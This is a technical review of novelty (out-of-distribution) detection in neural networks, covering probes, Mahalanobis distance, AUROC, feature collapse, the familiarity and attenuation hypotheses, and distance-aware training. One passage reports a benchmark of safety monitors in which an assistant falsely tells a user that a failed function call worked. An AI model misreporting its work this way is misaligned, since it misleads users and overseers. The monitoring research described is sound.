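# Can the internal representations of large models reveal that a situation is genuinely novel?

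## What counts as novel to a model, and how detection is measured

Novelty detection, also called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, is the task of telling whether an input to a machine-learning system is unlike the data the system was trained on. An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same source as some known body of data, and out-of-distribution if it comes from a different one. The task matters because a network produces an answer for any input. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs will label a photograph of an airplane as one or the other, sometimes with high confidence, and the label alone does not show that it is wrong. Engineers therefore look for signs of novelty in the numbers the network computes on the way to its answer. For large models, whose training data include much of the public web, it is unclear whether such signs exist. Training may leave a detectable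 difference between strange and familiar inputs, or it may lead the model to represent a strange input so much like a familiar one that no difference remains.

### Layers, hidden states and probes

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) describes each vector as a running total, to which the parts of every layer add updates computed from its current value. Some updates also bring in information from earlier tokens, so "bank" gets a different vector after "river" than after "savings". A last step converts the final vector into a probability for each possible next token. A token's vector at a given layer is called a *hidden state*, and "representation" is the general word for such vectors.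 Many image models work the same way, with small patches of the picture in place of tokens.

Researchers can't interpret hidden states by eye, so they train *probes*, small classifiers that take a hidden state as input and predict some property of the text or image behind it. The researcher runs the model on labelled examples, saves the hidden states at one layer, fits the probe to most of them and tests it on the rest. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) reviews what can go wrong with this method. For instance, a flexible probe can memorise its training examples. One way to check for this is to scramble the labels and train the probe again. If it learns the scrambled labels nearly as well as the true ones, its success is little evidence about the model.

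A failed probe is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the hidden states may encode the information in different terms from the ones the probe was trained on. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Simple probes trained to tell black pieces from white reached only 62–75% accuracy. When researchers relabelled the pieces as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, the same kind of probe reached 99%.

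### Novel compared with what

Whether an input is novel depends on what one compares it with. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2020) defines novelty using E, everything a system has met so far; D, a task-specific measure of how unlike two things are; and δ, a threshold. A new thing w is novel if D(e, w) is greater than δ for every e in E. E includes everything the system has met, whether or not the system retained it, so a training text that left no trace in a model still does not count as novel. *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (2023) points out that, under a definition of this kind, one cannot compare two systems on the "same" novelty unless they have met exactly the same things.

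For a large model, E can be any of three kinds of data, and the one a researcher chooses is called the *reference data*. The first is pretraining data, the vast general collection from which the model first learns. The second is fine-tuning data, a smaller set that developers then use to adapt the model to a job or to rules of conduct. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of a model fine-tuned to summarise news that receives a cooking recipe. The third is a sample of normal inputs from deployment, or a stand-in for one. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) uses about 40,000 harmless prompts from three public datasets and treats any marked departure from them as a possible threat.

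The choice of reference data can change whether a situation counts as novel. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of unforeseen alignment failures. They trained safety monitors on conversations in which function calls (requests from the model to an outside program) always succeed. In one test, a call fails and the assistant tells the user that it worked. This is novel relative to the monitor's safety training but not relative to pretraining, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge, since the web is full of error messages and of people who cover up mistakes. Compared with a week of traffic from a company with unreliable servers, the failed call would be routine, though the lie about it might not be.

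Pretraining data are the most interesting reference for judging novelty, but also the hardest to use. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of 449 papers on language processing, needed a separate category, "assumed shift", for experiments in which researchers assumed, without checking, that their test data differed from the training data. The category had grown, probably because pretraining collections are too large to analyse and often not public. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution data as blurry for models trained on web-scale text. Where the training data are open, their overlap with test data can be estimated. *OODBench* (2026), a test for models that take both images and text, reports with 95% confidence that at least 90% of open models share no more than 5% of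 a set of its images with their training collections. For closed models, outsiders can only infer what the training data contained. Most firm results on novelty in large models therefore concern novelty relative to fine-tuning data or a sample of normal inputs, and they may not hold for novelty relative to pretraining data.

### Kinds of novelty, and what resembles it

In a *covariate shift*, familiar content appears in a new form. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of cartoons in place of photographs and typed characters in place of handwritten ones. The correct label stays the same. Formally, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes, while p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input, does not. In a *semantic shift*, the content is new, like the airplane shown to the cat-and-dog classifier, and none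 of the available labels is right. Researchers call the shift "near" OOD when the new content resembles the old and "far" OOD when it does not.

Experiments often mix the two kinds. Researchers usually train a model on one dataset and test it on another, and the two datasets differ in cameras and processing as well as in subject matter. Dietterich (2021), in the lecture course *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, warns that these global differences make detection easier than it would be in most real uses. His example is a system that sorted photographs of freshwater insects into 54 classes with about 90% accuracy. The United States has about 1,200 species of these insects, and all of them would be photographed with the same camera. The system was unusable because its error rate at telling new kinds from known ones was roughly 20%.

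A new object also differs from a new combination of familiar parts. Experimenters can create such a combination by withholding every training example in which two particular operations occur together, while keeping many examples of each alone. A detector that checked each operation separately would find nothing unusual in the withheld pair. The failed function call is arguably such a case, because function calls, errors and false reassurances are all familiar to the monitor and only their combination is new.

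Difficulty is something else again. A long multiplication may defeat a model that has met thousands like it. Ambiguity is different too, and here the literature distinguishes two sorts of uncertainty. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is inherent in the question, as with a coin toss or a photograph too blurred to show which animal it is. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data would reduce it. Liang and colleagues give the standard decomposition, in which θ stands for the model's parameters, H for entropy (a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is), E for an average over plausible settings of θ, and I for mutual information:

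H[y | x] = E[ H[y | x, θ] ] + I[y; θ | x]

Comparing many versions of a model, all consistent with the training data, can separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. If every version gives heads and tails equal odds, the uncertainty is aleatoric. If each version is sure of its answer but the answers conflict, it is epistemic. The split depends on the setting. For example, two classes that overlap on one measurement may separate cleanly with a second. For large language models, this calculation is mostly infeasible because they have too many parameters for anyone to examine all the plausible combinations of values.

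Neither novelty nor epistemic uncertainty guarantees the other. A question about an obscure person's birthday is ordinary in form, but a model may still not know the answer. A model can also be confident about a novel input. Li and colleagues describe a classifier of cars and trucks that is shown a dog. If the dog happens to share the features that separate trucks from cars, the classifier will confidently answer "truck".

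Boult and colleagues measure danger separately from novelty, as *regret*, which is the loss from the action a system took minus the loss from the best action available. They tested a controller that balances a pole on a simulated cart. It performed as well as before across a wide range of new values for gravity or pole length, but the pole fell when a sideways force, which the controller had not been set up for, acted on the cart. A novelty detector will flag harmless novel changes as well as harmful ones. For example, one detector that Feng and colleagues tried flagged nearly every harmless conversation they had translated into Swahili.

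### Measuring distance and counting errors

A *distance score* expresses novelty as a number, computed from how far a hidden state lies from the hidden states of the reference data. Ordinary straight-line distance does this badly, because the reference data spread widely in some directions and hardly at all in others. *Mahalanobis distance* corrects for the spread. With μ for the mean of the reference hidden states and Σ for their covariance matrix, which records how much they vary in each direction and how the directions vary together, the distance of a hidden state h is

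d(h) = √( (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) )

Suppose hidden states consist of two numbers, with mean (0, 0), variances 4 and 0.25, and no correlation. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both an ordinary distance of 2 from the mean. The Mahalanobis distance of (2, 0) is √(2²/4) = 1, which is unremarkable. For (0, 2) it is √(2²/0.25) = 4, far outside the usual range, because the reference data barely vary in that direction. Some papers leave out the square root, which changes the values but not their ranking. With a classifier, researchers usually measure the distance to each class mean and keep the smallest.

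Researchers need novel inputs to test a novelty score, even if the detector was built without any. The most common measure is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random novel input scores higher than a random familiar one. Suppose three familiar inputs score 1, 2 and 3, and two novel inputs score 2.5 and 4. The novel input at 4 scores higher than all three familiar ones, and the one at 2.5 scores higher than two, so the novel input scores higher in five of the six pairs and the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the ranking is reversed. When Ganguly and colleagues compared 10,000 safe texts with 2,000 toxic ones, ordinary distance from the safe texts gave an AUROC of 0.733 and Mahalanobis distance gave 0.944.

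A working detector also needs a specific threshold, whereas AUROC averages over all thresholds. The *false positive rate at a fixed detection rate* is more concrete. It is the share of familiar inputs a detector flags when its threshold is set to catch, for example, 95% of novel ones. In the toy example, catching both novel inputs requires a threshold below 2.5, which also flags the familiar input at 3, so the false positive rate is one in three. Feng and colleagues fix the false positive rate instead, allowing false alarms on 1% of normal conversations and counting how many failures the monitor catches. This is more practical because the threshold can be set with familiar data alone, whereas a threshold for 95% detection requires some knowledge of how novel inputs score.

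A detector with an excellent AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms when novel inputs are rare, because AUROC does not depend on how common they are. Suppose the scores of familiar and novel inputs follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart for an AUROC of 0.99. A threshold that catches 95% of the novel inputs then flags 5% of the familiar ones. If one input in a thousand is novel, 100,000 inputs include 100 novel ones and 99,900 familiar ones. The detector catches 95 of the novel inputs but also flags about 5,000 familiar ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are genuine. A stricter threshold that flags only 1% of familiar inputs still produces about 1,000 false alarms and catches 83 novel inputs. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) therefore recommends measures based on precision, the share of alarms that are genuine, when novel inputs are rare.

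### Present, readable, used

Whether internal representations can reveal novelty depends on three questions. Do the hidden states differ between novel and familiar inputs? Can anyone detect that difference without already having examples of the novelty? Does the model use the difference to produce its answer?

An experiment in Dietterich's lectures measured how much information about novelty a network's hidden states contain and how much of it a common score extracts. A network learned to classify six of the ten kinds of picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, and the other four kinds were used as novel inputs. The common score, based on the network's strongest output, separated novel from familiar pictures with an AUROC of 0.776. A second classifier, trained on the same network's hidden states with labelled examples of the novel kinds, reached 0.905. The gap of 0.129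 reflects information that was in the hidden states but that the common score did not extract. When the network itself was trained on all ten kinds, the figure rose to 0.987, so the pictures contained information worth a further 0.082 that the original hidden states lacked, at least in any form the second classifier could find. Such losses are characteristic of *feature collapse*, in which a network maps different inputs to nearly the same representation.

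Novelty is hard to detect in hidden states without examples of it because, as Li and colleagues found, only a few directions separate a given novelty from the familiar data, and the rest add noise to the Mahalanobis distance. When they used examples of the novelty to select the helpful directions, the distance's AUROC rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But directions selected for one kind of novelty made detection of other kinds worse. A probe trained on known novelties may therefore show that the hidden states differ, yet be of little help in detecting new kinds of novelty.

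A model's hidden states can contain information that doesn't affect its output. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) followed a language model through its training and found that a probe could tell from the hidden states whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural before the model's predictions reflected it. To show that a model uses such information, researchers have to remove it and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

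*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) did this for truth rather than novelty. The researchers took a probe that separates true from false statements in a language model and split the model's hidden states into components with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Deleting 16 components that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer flipped the answer on 13% of statements, and deleting 54 flipped it on 27%. Deleting 16 components that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, compared with 1% for random components. On statements that weren't used to select the components, the gap between the shared and probe-only components was smaller, 12% against 8.5%. Much of what the probe relied on therefore had little effect on the model's answers, and the same could be true of a probe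 that detects novelty.

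## How classifiers come to treat new things as familiar

An image classifier is trained only to give each example the right label, so a feature of the image is useful if it helps distinguish the training classes. A feature that all the classes share, or that never varies in the training data, doesn't help, and the network may discard it at any layer. If that feature would have distinguished a new kind of object from familiar ones, the object's hidden state will resemble those of familiar images. Feature collapse can therefore occur in a classifier with excellent accuracy on familiar images, and it can't be detected by measuring that accuracy.

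### Why training discards the marks of an outsider

In *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020), van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues named feature collapse and gave a toy example of how it arises. Each input consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, both drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The label is the sign of x₁, occasionally flipped at random. The best possible classifier uses only the sign of x₁, whatever the training method. The input (1, 1000) is very unusual, because its second number is a thousand standard deviations from the mean. But a network that has learned the best rule can discard x₂, and then (1, 1000) and (1, 0) get the same hidden state, so no detector that reads this state can tell them apart.

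Whether this is a fault depends on what x₂ measures. If the two numbers are medical readings, a doctor would want to know about the 1000. If x₂ is the temperature on a distant planet, the network should ignore it. The training data don't determine which case applies. Forcing the network to respond to every change in its input also has a drawback, as van Amersfoort and colleagues point out, because it must then represent variation unrelated to the label.

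Their follow-up, *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021), shows the effect in two dimensions. The researchers trained a network to separate two round clusters of points, then passed a grid of unrelated points through it. The network squashed the plane almost to a line, and a point that had been far from both clusters landed on top of one of them. In a larger test, they trained a network on CIFAR-10 and used photographs of house numbers as novel inputs. The network labelled 93.6% of familiar pictures correctly, but one detector built on it had an AUROC of 0.498, no better than chance. Another detector design reached 0.876 on the same type of network, so collapse can be partial. Both designs reached about 0.96 on a network constrained to preserve distances, but that network also had a different architecture, so the constraint may not explain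 all of the improvement.

*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2022) notes that a classifier may do best on its training data by exploiting an accidental pattern in that data, and can then discard much of the rest of the input.

Classifiers also tend towards a regular geometry called *neural collapse*, which *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) summarises. In the last layer before the output, the hidden states of each class bunch tightly around their mean, and the means of C classes spread out evenly in C − 1 dimensions. Three classes, for example, form a flat triangle with a dense clump at each corner. Unlike feature collapse, which concerns inputs from outside the training classes, neural collapse describes the training classes themselves. Even so, a space with so few directions leaves little room for a new input to stand out. The evidence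 on the effects of neural collapse is mixed. *Beyond the Class Subspace* cites one group that found it harmful to novelty detection and another that built a detector from its regular geometry.

Earlier layers may retain information that the last layer has lost through collapse. Jimenez (2023), in *Vecchia Gaussian Process Ensembles on Internal Representations of Deep Neural Networks*, estimated uncertainty from the outputs of several hidden layers of an already trained network and found that this could work despite feature collapse. However, *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that neural collapse can also occur in intermediate layers.

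### Missing information and unweighted information

Li and colleagues found a clear case of collapse in a ResNet-18, a standard image network, that they trained on CIFAR-10 pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks. The network reached 95% accuracy, but when they gave it pictures of dogs, their hidden states overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar pictures with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Fur alone is enough to tell a cat from an airplane or a truck, so the network could classify its training pictures without learning what separates cats from dogs.

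A network with three classes is easy to fault, so Li and colleagues also examined four networks trained on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Two were ResNets and two were vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The novel images came from ImageNet-OOD, which contains objects outside the 1,000 classes; Textures; and iNaturalist, a set of wildlife photographs. For each network and collection, the researchers trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on labelled hidden states of both familiar and novel images. A real detector has no labelled novel images to learn from, so the oracle's AUROC on images it was not trained on estimates the best that any detector could do with those hidden states.

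The oracle makes it possible to divide a detector's error into parts. Write A(all) for the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance over all directions of the hidden state, A(selected) for its AUROC over only the most helpful directions, and A(oracle) for the oracle's. Then

1 − A(all) = [1 − A(oracle)] + [A(selected) − A(all)] + [A(oracle) − A(selected)]

The first bracket is error from *indistinguishable features*, where the hidden states lack the information. The second is error from *irrelevant features*, where the information is present but the distance gives too much weight to directions unrelated to the novelty. The third is the remaining error. Suppose the three AUROCs are 0.75, 0.86 and 0.90. The total error of 0.25 is then 0.10 from missing information, 0.11 from irrelevant directions and 0.04 from other causes.

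On ImageNet-OOD, even the oracle could not cleanly separate familiar from novel images. Li and colleagues call this part of the error irreducible, which is a little stronger than their measurement supports. The oracle is linear and uses only the last layer before the output, so a more flexible classifier, or one that also used earlier layers, might separate the images better.

Li and colleagues gained more than ten points by selecting directions because this removed irrelevant features. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to familiar and novel hidden states together, and kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the highest AUROC. For the vision transformers, this closed nearly the whole gap between Mahalanobis distance and the oracle. In one vision transformer, though, the 32 directions that helped to detect ImageNet-OOD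 made detection of Textures and iNaturalist considerably worse. Two existing scores, relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM, are designed to discount unhelpful directions using familiar data alone, but they brought little or no improvement on the vision transformers.

### Confidence in the wrong label

Many detectors use the network's uncertainty about its label instead of a distance between hidden states. The most common one flags an input when the highest class probability is low. But a network can be confident about an object that fits none of its labels. Li and colleagues tested a small network on their example of a dog mistaken for a truck, and its confidence was nearly identical for dogs and real trucks.

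Detectors can mistake familiar images for novel ones, and the reverse. A familiar photograph that contains several objects may have more than one right label, which makes the network uncertain about it. Scores based on uncertainty separated such photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Pictures of striped surfaces from Textures produced as much confidence as familiar images did, and detection was close to chance. When Li and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed as familiar, 66.5% of novel images also passed, on average over 14 networks and the three novel collections.

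Part of this failure may come from the test data. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) cites an audit that found 20% of Textures to overlap with the ImageNet classes, so confidence on those images is justified. The same may be true of Li and colleagues' test on text, which used BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At the same threshold, about 95% of examples from a collection of image captions passed as familiar. The captions are a new source, but the task and its three labels are the same, so the model's confidence may have been justified. The test data is less likely to explain the result for sentence pairs adapted from a question-answering dataset, where the task was different and 83–88% still passed.

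### Ensembles, outliers and scale

Li and colleagues argue that the usual remedies don't fix the mismatch, because each still depends on a model that can only assign inputs to familiar classes.

*Ensembles* combine several trained networks and treat disagreement among them as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate. With unlimited data it would disappear, because every plausible version of the model would give the same answers, even though the world would still contain new objects. They trained a final layer to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks using an existing network's features, and estimated the range of plausible final layers. As the training set grew, novelty detection got worse and approached the performance of a single model. However, the experiment varied only the final layer. Separately trained networks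 might learn different features, and so disagree about a new object even when final layers that share the same features would agree.

*Outlier exposure* adds a collection of stray images to the training data. The network learns to label familiar images correctly and to spread its probability evenly over the classes for the stray ones. When Li and colleagues applied this method to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, detection improved on most collections of new objects but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the stray photographs. The network's accuracy on familiar objects in altered form (covariate shift) also fell by more than ten percentage points.

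Another remedy is to add a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly assigned bottles and cans to the extra class, since they resemble cups, but it failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The extra class works when the designers can roughly guess what the new objects will be.

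Performance improves slowly as networks and their training data grow. The largest of the twelve models Li and colleagues compared was a version of DINOv2, which Meta released in 2023 and trained on an internet-scale collection of unlabeled images. Even with this model, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was over 5%. The best ordinary detector did worse, and a better choice of directions would have closed much of the gap between them.

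The same measurements show how much broad pretraining helps. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, a detector using the highest raw class score accepted 80% of ImageNet-OOD images as familiar with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, and 45% with the largest DINOv2. Li and colleagues concede that pretraining over many classes generally improves detection. Training on a diverse collection encourages a network to learn a wider range of features, and some of these may happen to separate new things from the familiar classes.

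Pretraining can also help because the network has already seen the kinds of objects used to test it. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks, some of which had first trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the ImageNet-OOD images were taken. Those networks' AUROC on ImageNet-OOD jumped, while their accuracy on familiar images hardly changed. The test objects were absent from their fine-tuning data but not from their pretraining data, so the jump doesn't show whether pretraining helps with objects that appear in neither.

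### Familiar features that go missing

In *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (2022), Dietterich and Guyer divided the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures, into 10 known classes, 10 novel ones and 80 auxiliary ones. A network trained only on the known classes separated known from novel pictures with an AUROC of 0.757. Adding the auxiliary classes to the training raised the AUROC to 0.886, even though the novel classes were still excluded and the score used only the network's outputs for the 10 known classes. Broader training therefore helped the network separate out classes it had not been trained on, but those classes were probably not very far from the auxiliary ones, because many CIFAR-100 classes are similar to others in the collection.

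Dietterich and Guyer ran this experiment to test an explanation of why detectors work at all. A classifier computes a raw score, or *logit*, for each class before it converts the scores to probabilities. The logit for class k is a weighted sum of the features z in the last hidden state:

logit(k) = w(k,1)·z(1) + w(k,2)·z(2) + …

Many features are active when the image contains a certain pattern and close to zero otherwise. A novel object has fewer of the patterns that belong to any known class, so even its largest logit tends to be low. According to the *familiarity hypothesis*, detectors based on logits succeed mainly because familiar features are absent, and new features contribute little.

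Counts of active features fit this account. In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, images of those classes activated about 10 features above a threshold of 1, while images of the other four activated about 6. In plots of the hidden states, the known classes form clusters away from the centre, and most novel images lie near it.

The counts alone don't show whether the missing features belong to the object or its background. To find out, Dietterich and Guyer trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, including dogs, boats and trains. They then blurred only the object in each test image and recorded which features changed. The blur preserved the object's outline, so the method may miss features that respond only to shape. *Presence* features become less active when the object is blurred, and *absence* features become more active. Either kind can have a positive or negative weight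 for a given class, which makes four types. The last column of the table shows how much each type lowered the largest logit for one novel image, compared with its average for known images.

| Feature type | Effect of blurring on its activity | Weight for the class | Reduction in the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive presence | Falls | Positive | 6.232 |
| Negative absence | Rises | Negative | 1.114 |
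| Negative presence | Falls | Negative | 0.130 |
| Positive absence | Rises | Positive | 0.050 |

Negative presence features, which count against a class when some pattern appears, contributed almost nothing to the low score. They should have mattered most if new features had been responsible. This image had the lowest logit, so it is an extreme case, but across all 857 novel images, positive presence features accounted for nearly all the variation in the novelty score.

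Dietterich and Guyer tested two further predictions. The first was that the largest logit should detect novelty better than Mahalanobis distance, because the logit uses only the features that matter to one class. It did so in all five tests, for example with an AUROC of 0.883 against 0.597 on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues' account of irrelevant features would predict the same result, so this test does not favour the familiarity hypothesis over theirs. The second was that hiding a familiar object should make it look novel. When the researchers compared blurred known objects with unblurred novel ones, the AUROC fell from 0.671 to 0.540, so a detector of this kind would raise many false alarms for objects that are partly out of view.

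If the hypothesis is right, a detector could miss new objects made of familiar parts. A strange vehicle with ordinary wheels, windows and headlights would activate the features that normally indicate a car, so the car logit would stay high. Dietterich and Guyer found signs of this in the novel images that the detector scored as least novel, where positive presence features contributed more to the logit than they did on average for known images. They also expect a detector to fail when a photo contains both a familiar and a novel object, because the familiar one activates all the features the detector relies on. A detector might still flag an odd combination of parts if some of the network's features respond to how parts are arranged, since those features would not activate.

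Dietterich and Guyer suspect that the limitation is inherent in learning from data without the novel classes. They compare it to a 1970 experiment in which Blakemore and Cooper raised some kittens among only vertical stripes and others among only horizontal ones. The kittens were later almost blind to lines in the direction they had not seen.

Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, tried to measure new features directly. They used a type of network whose computation on each image reduces to a single linear map, which shows what parts of the input the network used. Their novelty score grows with the mismatch between this map and the image, and they added it to an ordinary distance score. In one test, rockets were the normal class and airplanes were the anomalies. The distance score alone missed many airplanes because their hidden states lie close to those of rockets.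 Adding the novelty score reduced missed anomalies by up to 40% across three benchmarks, but that figure depends on thresholds chosen with knowledge of the right answers. The gain in AUROC was smaller. On ten closely related pairs such as rockets and airplanes, their full method reached an AUROC of 0.911, against 0.894 for the best earlier method. Even so, the images contained evidence of novelty that the distance between hidden states did not capture.

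### Outputs that drift towards a constant

Weak activation on unfamiliar inputs also affects the network's answers. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs move away from the training data, outputs often approach the best guess the network could make without any input. They call this guess the *optimal constant solution*:

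f* = the constant f that minimises the average of loss(f, yᵢ) over the training labels yᵢ

For a classifier, f* is the frequency of each class in the training data. If ten classes are equally common, the output drifts towards 10% for each. Kang and colleagues found this tendency on seven image datasets and one dataset of product reviews, and with three loss functions.

Kang and colleagues traced the drift to how signals pass through the layers. Each layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix of weights and adds a fixed vector, the *bias*. After training, the weight matrices respond mainly to a few directions, and the hidden states of familiar inputs lie largely along them. The hidden states of unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside those directions, so each multiplication shrinks them, and the effect builds up over the later layers. The biases then dominate the output, and on their own they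 produce something close to f*. The researchers observed these steps in networks trained on digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and proved, for a simplified type of network, that the final features can become small in this way.

This drift matters for whether a model uses information about novelty, as well as whether its hidden states contain it. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each action open to a classifier: +1 for a right label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any one class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so abstaining has the highest predicted reward under the constant solution. As the researchers added noise to the images, this network abstained more often, without any training on noisy images. A standard classifier trained on the same images almost never abstained, because its constant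 solution is a mixture of class labels. A network can therefore respond to novelty by abstaining or by choosing a label, depending on the default that its training objective creates.

The drift has known exceptions. When Kang and colleagues altered images of digits to mislead a network, the hidden states grew larger than normal and the outputs moved further from the constant. A network that estimated age from photographs also gave higher ages as the researchers added speckled noise. They suspect that it had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, the new noise activated a familiar feature, which is the kind of failure the familiarity hypothesis predicts.

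The exceptions help to reconcile Kang and colleagues' results with the confident errors that Li and colleagues found. Kang and colleagues mostly studied familiar objects under increasing distortion, and measured averages over whole datasets. Rotation and blur tend to remove familiar patterns, so the hidden states shrink towards the centre, where a detector can find them. But when a network trained to recognise cats is shown a dog, the image keeps most of the patterns the network uses for cats, so its hidden state is close to those of cats.

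### Information behind the small weights

Rabinowitz and colleagues accept that logit-based detectors respond to the absence of familiar features, but their *attenuation hypothesis* places the cause in the classifier's last step. Training gives a feature a small weight for every class to which it is irrelevant. For example, a feature that responds to feathers might have a weight near zero for "truck". A truck-shaped object covered in feathers would activate the feature strongly, yet the "truck" logit would barely change. The hidden state still contains the evidence of novelty, but multiplying it by a small weight removes it. The hypothesis challenges the idea that a trained network can represent novelty only as the absence of familiar features.

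Rabinowitz and colleagues illustrate this with one ImageNet class in a large vision transformer. Forty familiar images of the class had an average logit of 8.96. The novel images that the network assigned to the class most confidently averaged 8.14, which is too close for reliable separation. The full lists of features looked different for the two groups. Their proposed score, COSTARR, joins an image's features before and after weighting into one list and compares it with the average list for the predicted class. It then multiplies the similarity by a rescaled logit. The familiar images averaged 0.647 on this score and the novel ones 0.369.

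COSTARR needs only familiar data, so it bears on whether novelty can be detected from a hidden state without novel examples. Rabinowitz and colleagues tested it on five networks trained on ImageNet, using novel images from NINCO, a collection its makers had checked for overlap with the ImageNet classes. They measured accuracy over known and novel images together, counting a novel image as correct if the detector rejected it. COSTARR did best on all five networks. On the vision transformer it reached 0.788, compared with 0.723 for the largest logit.

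COSTARR's control experiments only partly support the explanation that small weights discard the decisive information. If that explanation is right, a version of COSTARR that uses only the weighted features should do clearly worse than one that uses only the unweighted features. With a ResNet-50, the weighted version scored 0.365 on NINCO and the unweighted version scored 0.681, on a measure that combines correct labelling with rejection of novel images. With the large vision transformer, the two versions scored 0.807 and 0.809, the full method scored 0.812, and the largest logit scored 0.706. Most of the transformer's improvement over the largest logit seems to come from comparing features one by one with the class average instead of adding them into a single number.

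Rabinowitz and colleagues also cast doubt on weak activation as a general sign of novelty. Dietterich and Guyer found smaller hidden states for novel objects, but earlier work on the PostMax detector, which Rabinowitz and colleagues cite, found larger ones. Their own tests showed no consistent pattern. In some networks, the typical size differs so much between known classes that novel objects fall in between. A detector that relied on size alone would rank some novel objects as more familiar than the training classes.

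## Training a network to preserve distances

Ordinary training can let a classifier represent a new kind of object as a familiar one, so from 2020 onwards several groups changed the training to build classifiers meant to have *distance awareness*, where uncertainty grows as an input moves away from the training data. In their designs, the *feature map*, which is every layer up to the last hidden state, has to keep different inputs apart, and the output layer has to turn distance from the training data into uncertainty. Training needs no examples of novelty, and in most of the designs the uncertainty also changes the network's answer.

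### What distance awareness requires

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, start from a worst case. A weather chatbot learns to sort weather queries, but its users may type anything. Suppose nature chooses the right answers for unfamiliar inputs so as to make the model's predictions as bad as possible. Under standard ways of scoring probabilities, the model's best strategy is then

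p(y | x) = p_model(y | x) · P(familiar) + p_uniform(y) · P(novel)

If a ten-class model gives "truck" a probability of 0.9, but the input has only a 0.2 chance of being familiar, the rule gives 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, where 0.1 is the probability of each class under an even spread. The assumption of a hostile nature is strong. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, a follow-up by Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), acknowledges that an unfamiliar object is often related to a known class. When a network sees a pickup truck for the first time, "truck" is a better answer than an even spread over all classes.

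To apply the rule, a model needs some measure of familiarity. Liu, Lin and colleagues call a classifier *input distance aware* if some summary u(x) of its predicted probabilities, such as their entropy, satisfies

u(x) = v( d(x, X) ), where d(x, X) = E‖x − x′‖²

Here X is the training data, x′ is a random example from it, ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between two inputs, and v is a monotonic function. Taken literally, the definition can treat an empty region as closer to the training data than the regions where the data lie. Suppose the data form two tight clusters, at −10 and +10 on a line. The average squared distance to the data is 100 from the empty midpoint, but (0 + 400)/2 = 200 from the centre of either cluster. The methods avoid this problem because they respond mainly to nearby training examples.

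An ordinary classifier's confidence depends on how far a hidden state lies from the boundary between classes. A hidden state far from all the training data can therefore get a very confident label if it is also far from the boundary.

A *Gaussian process* behaves as the definition requires. It is a probability distribution over functions, in which a *kernel* sets how strongly the function's values at two points are correlated. With the common kernel exp(−r²/2), where r is the distance between the points, nearby points have similar values and distant ones are almost independent. After one noise-free observation, the remaining variance at distance r is 1 − exp(−r²), which is 0.22 at a distance of 0.5, 0.63 at 1 and 0.98 at 2. However, a Gaussian process applied directly to pixels classifies images poorly, so these methods apply it to a network's hidden states, where it can use only the distances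 that the feature map has preserved.

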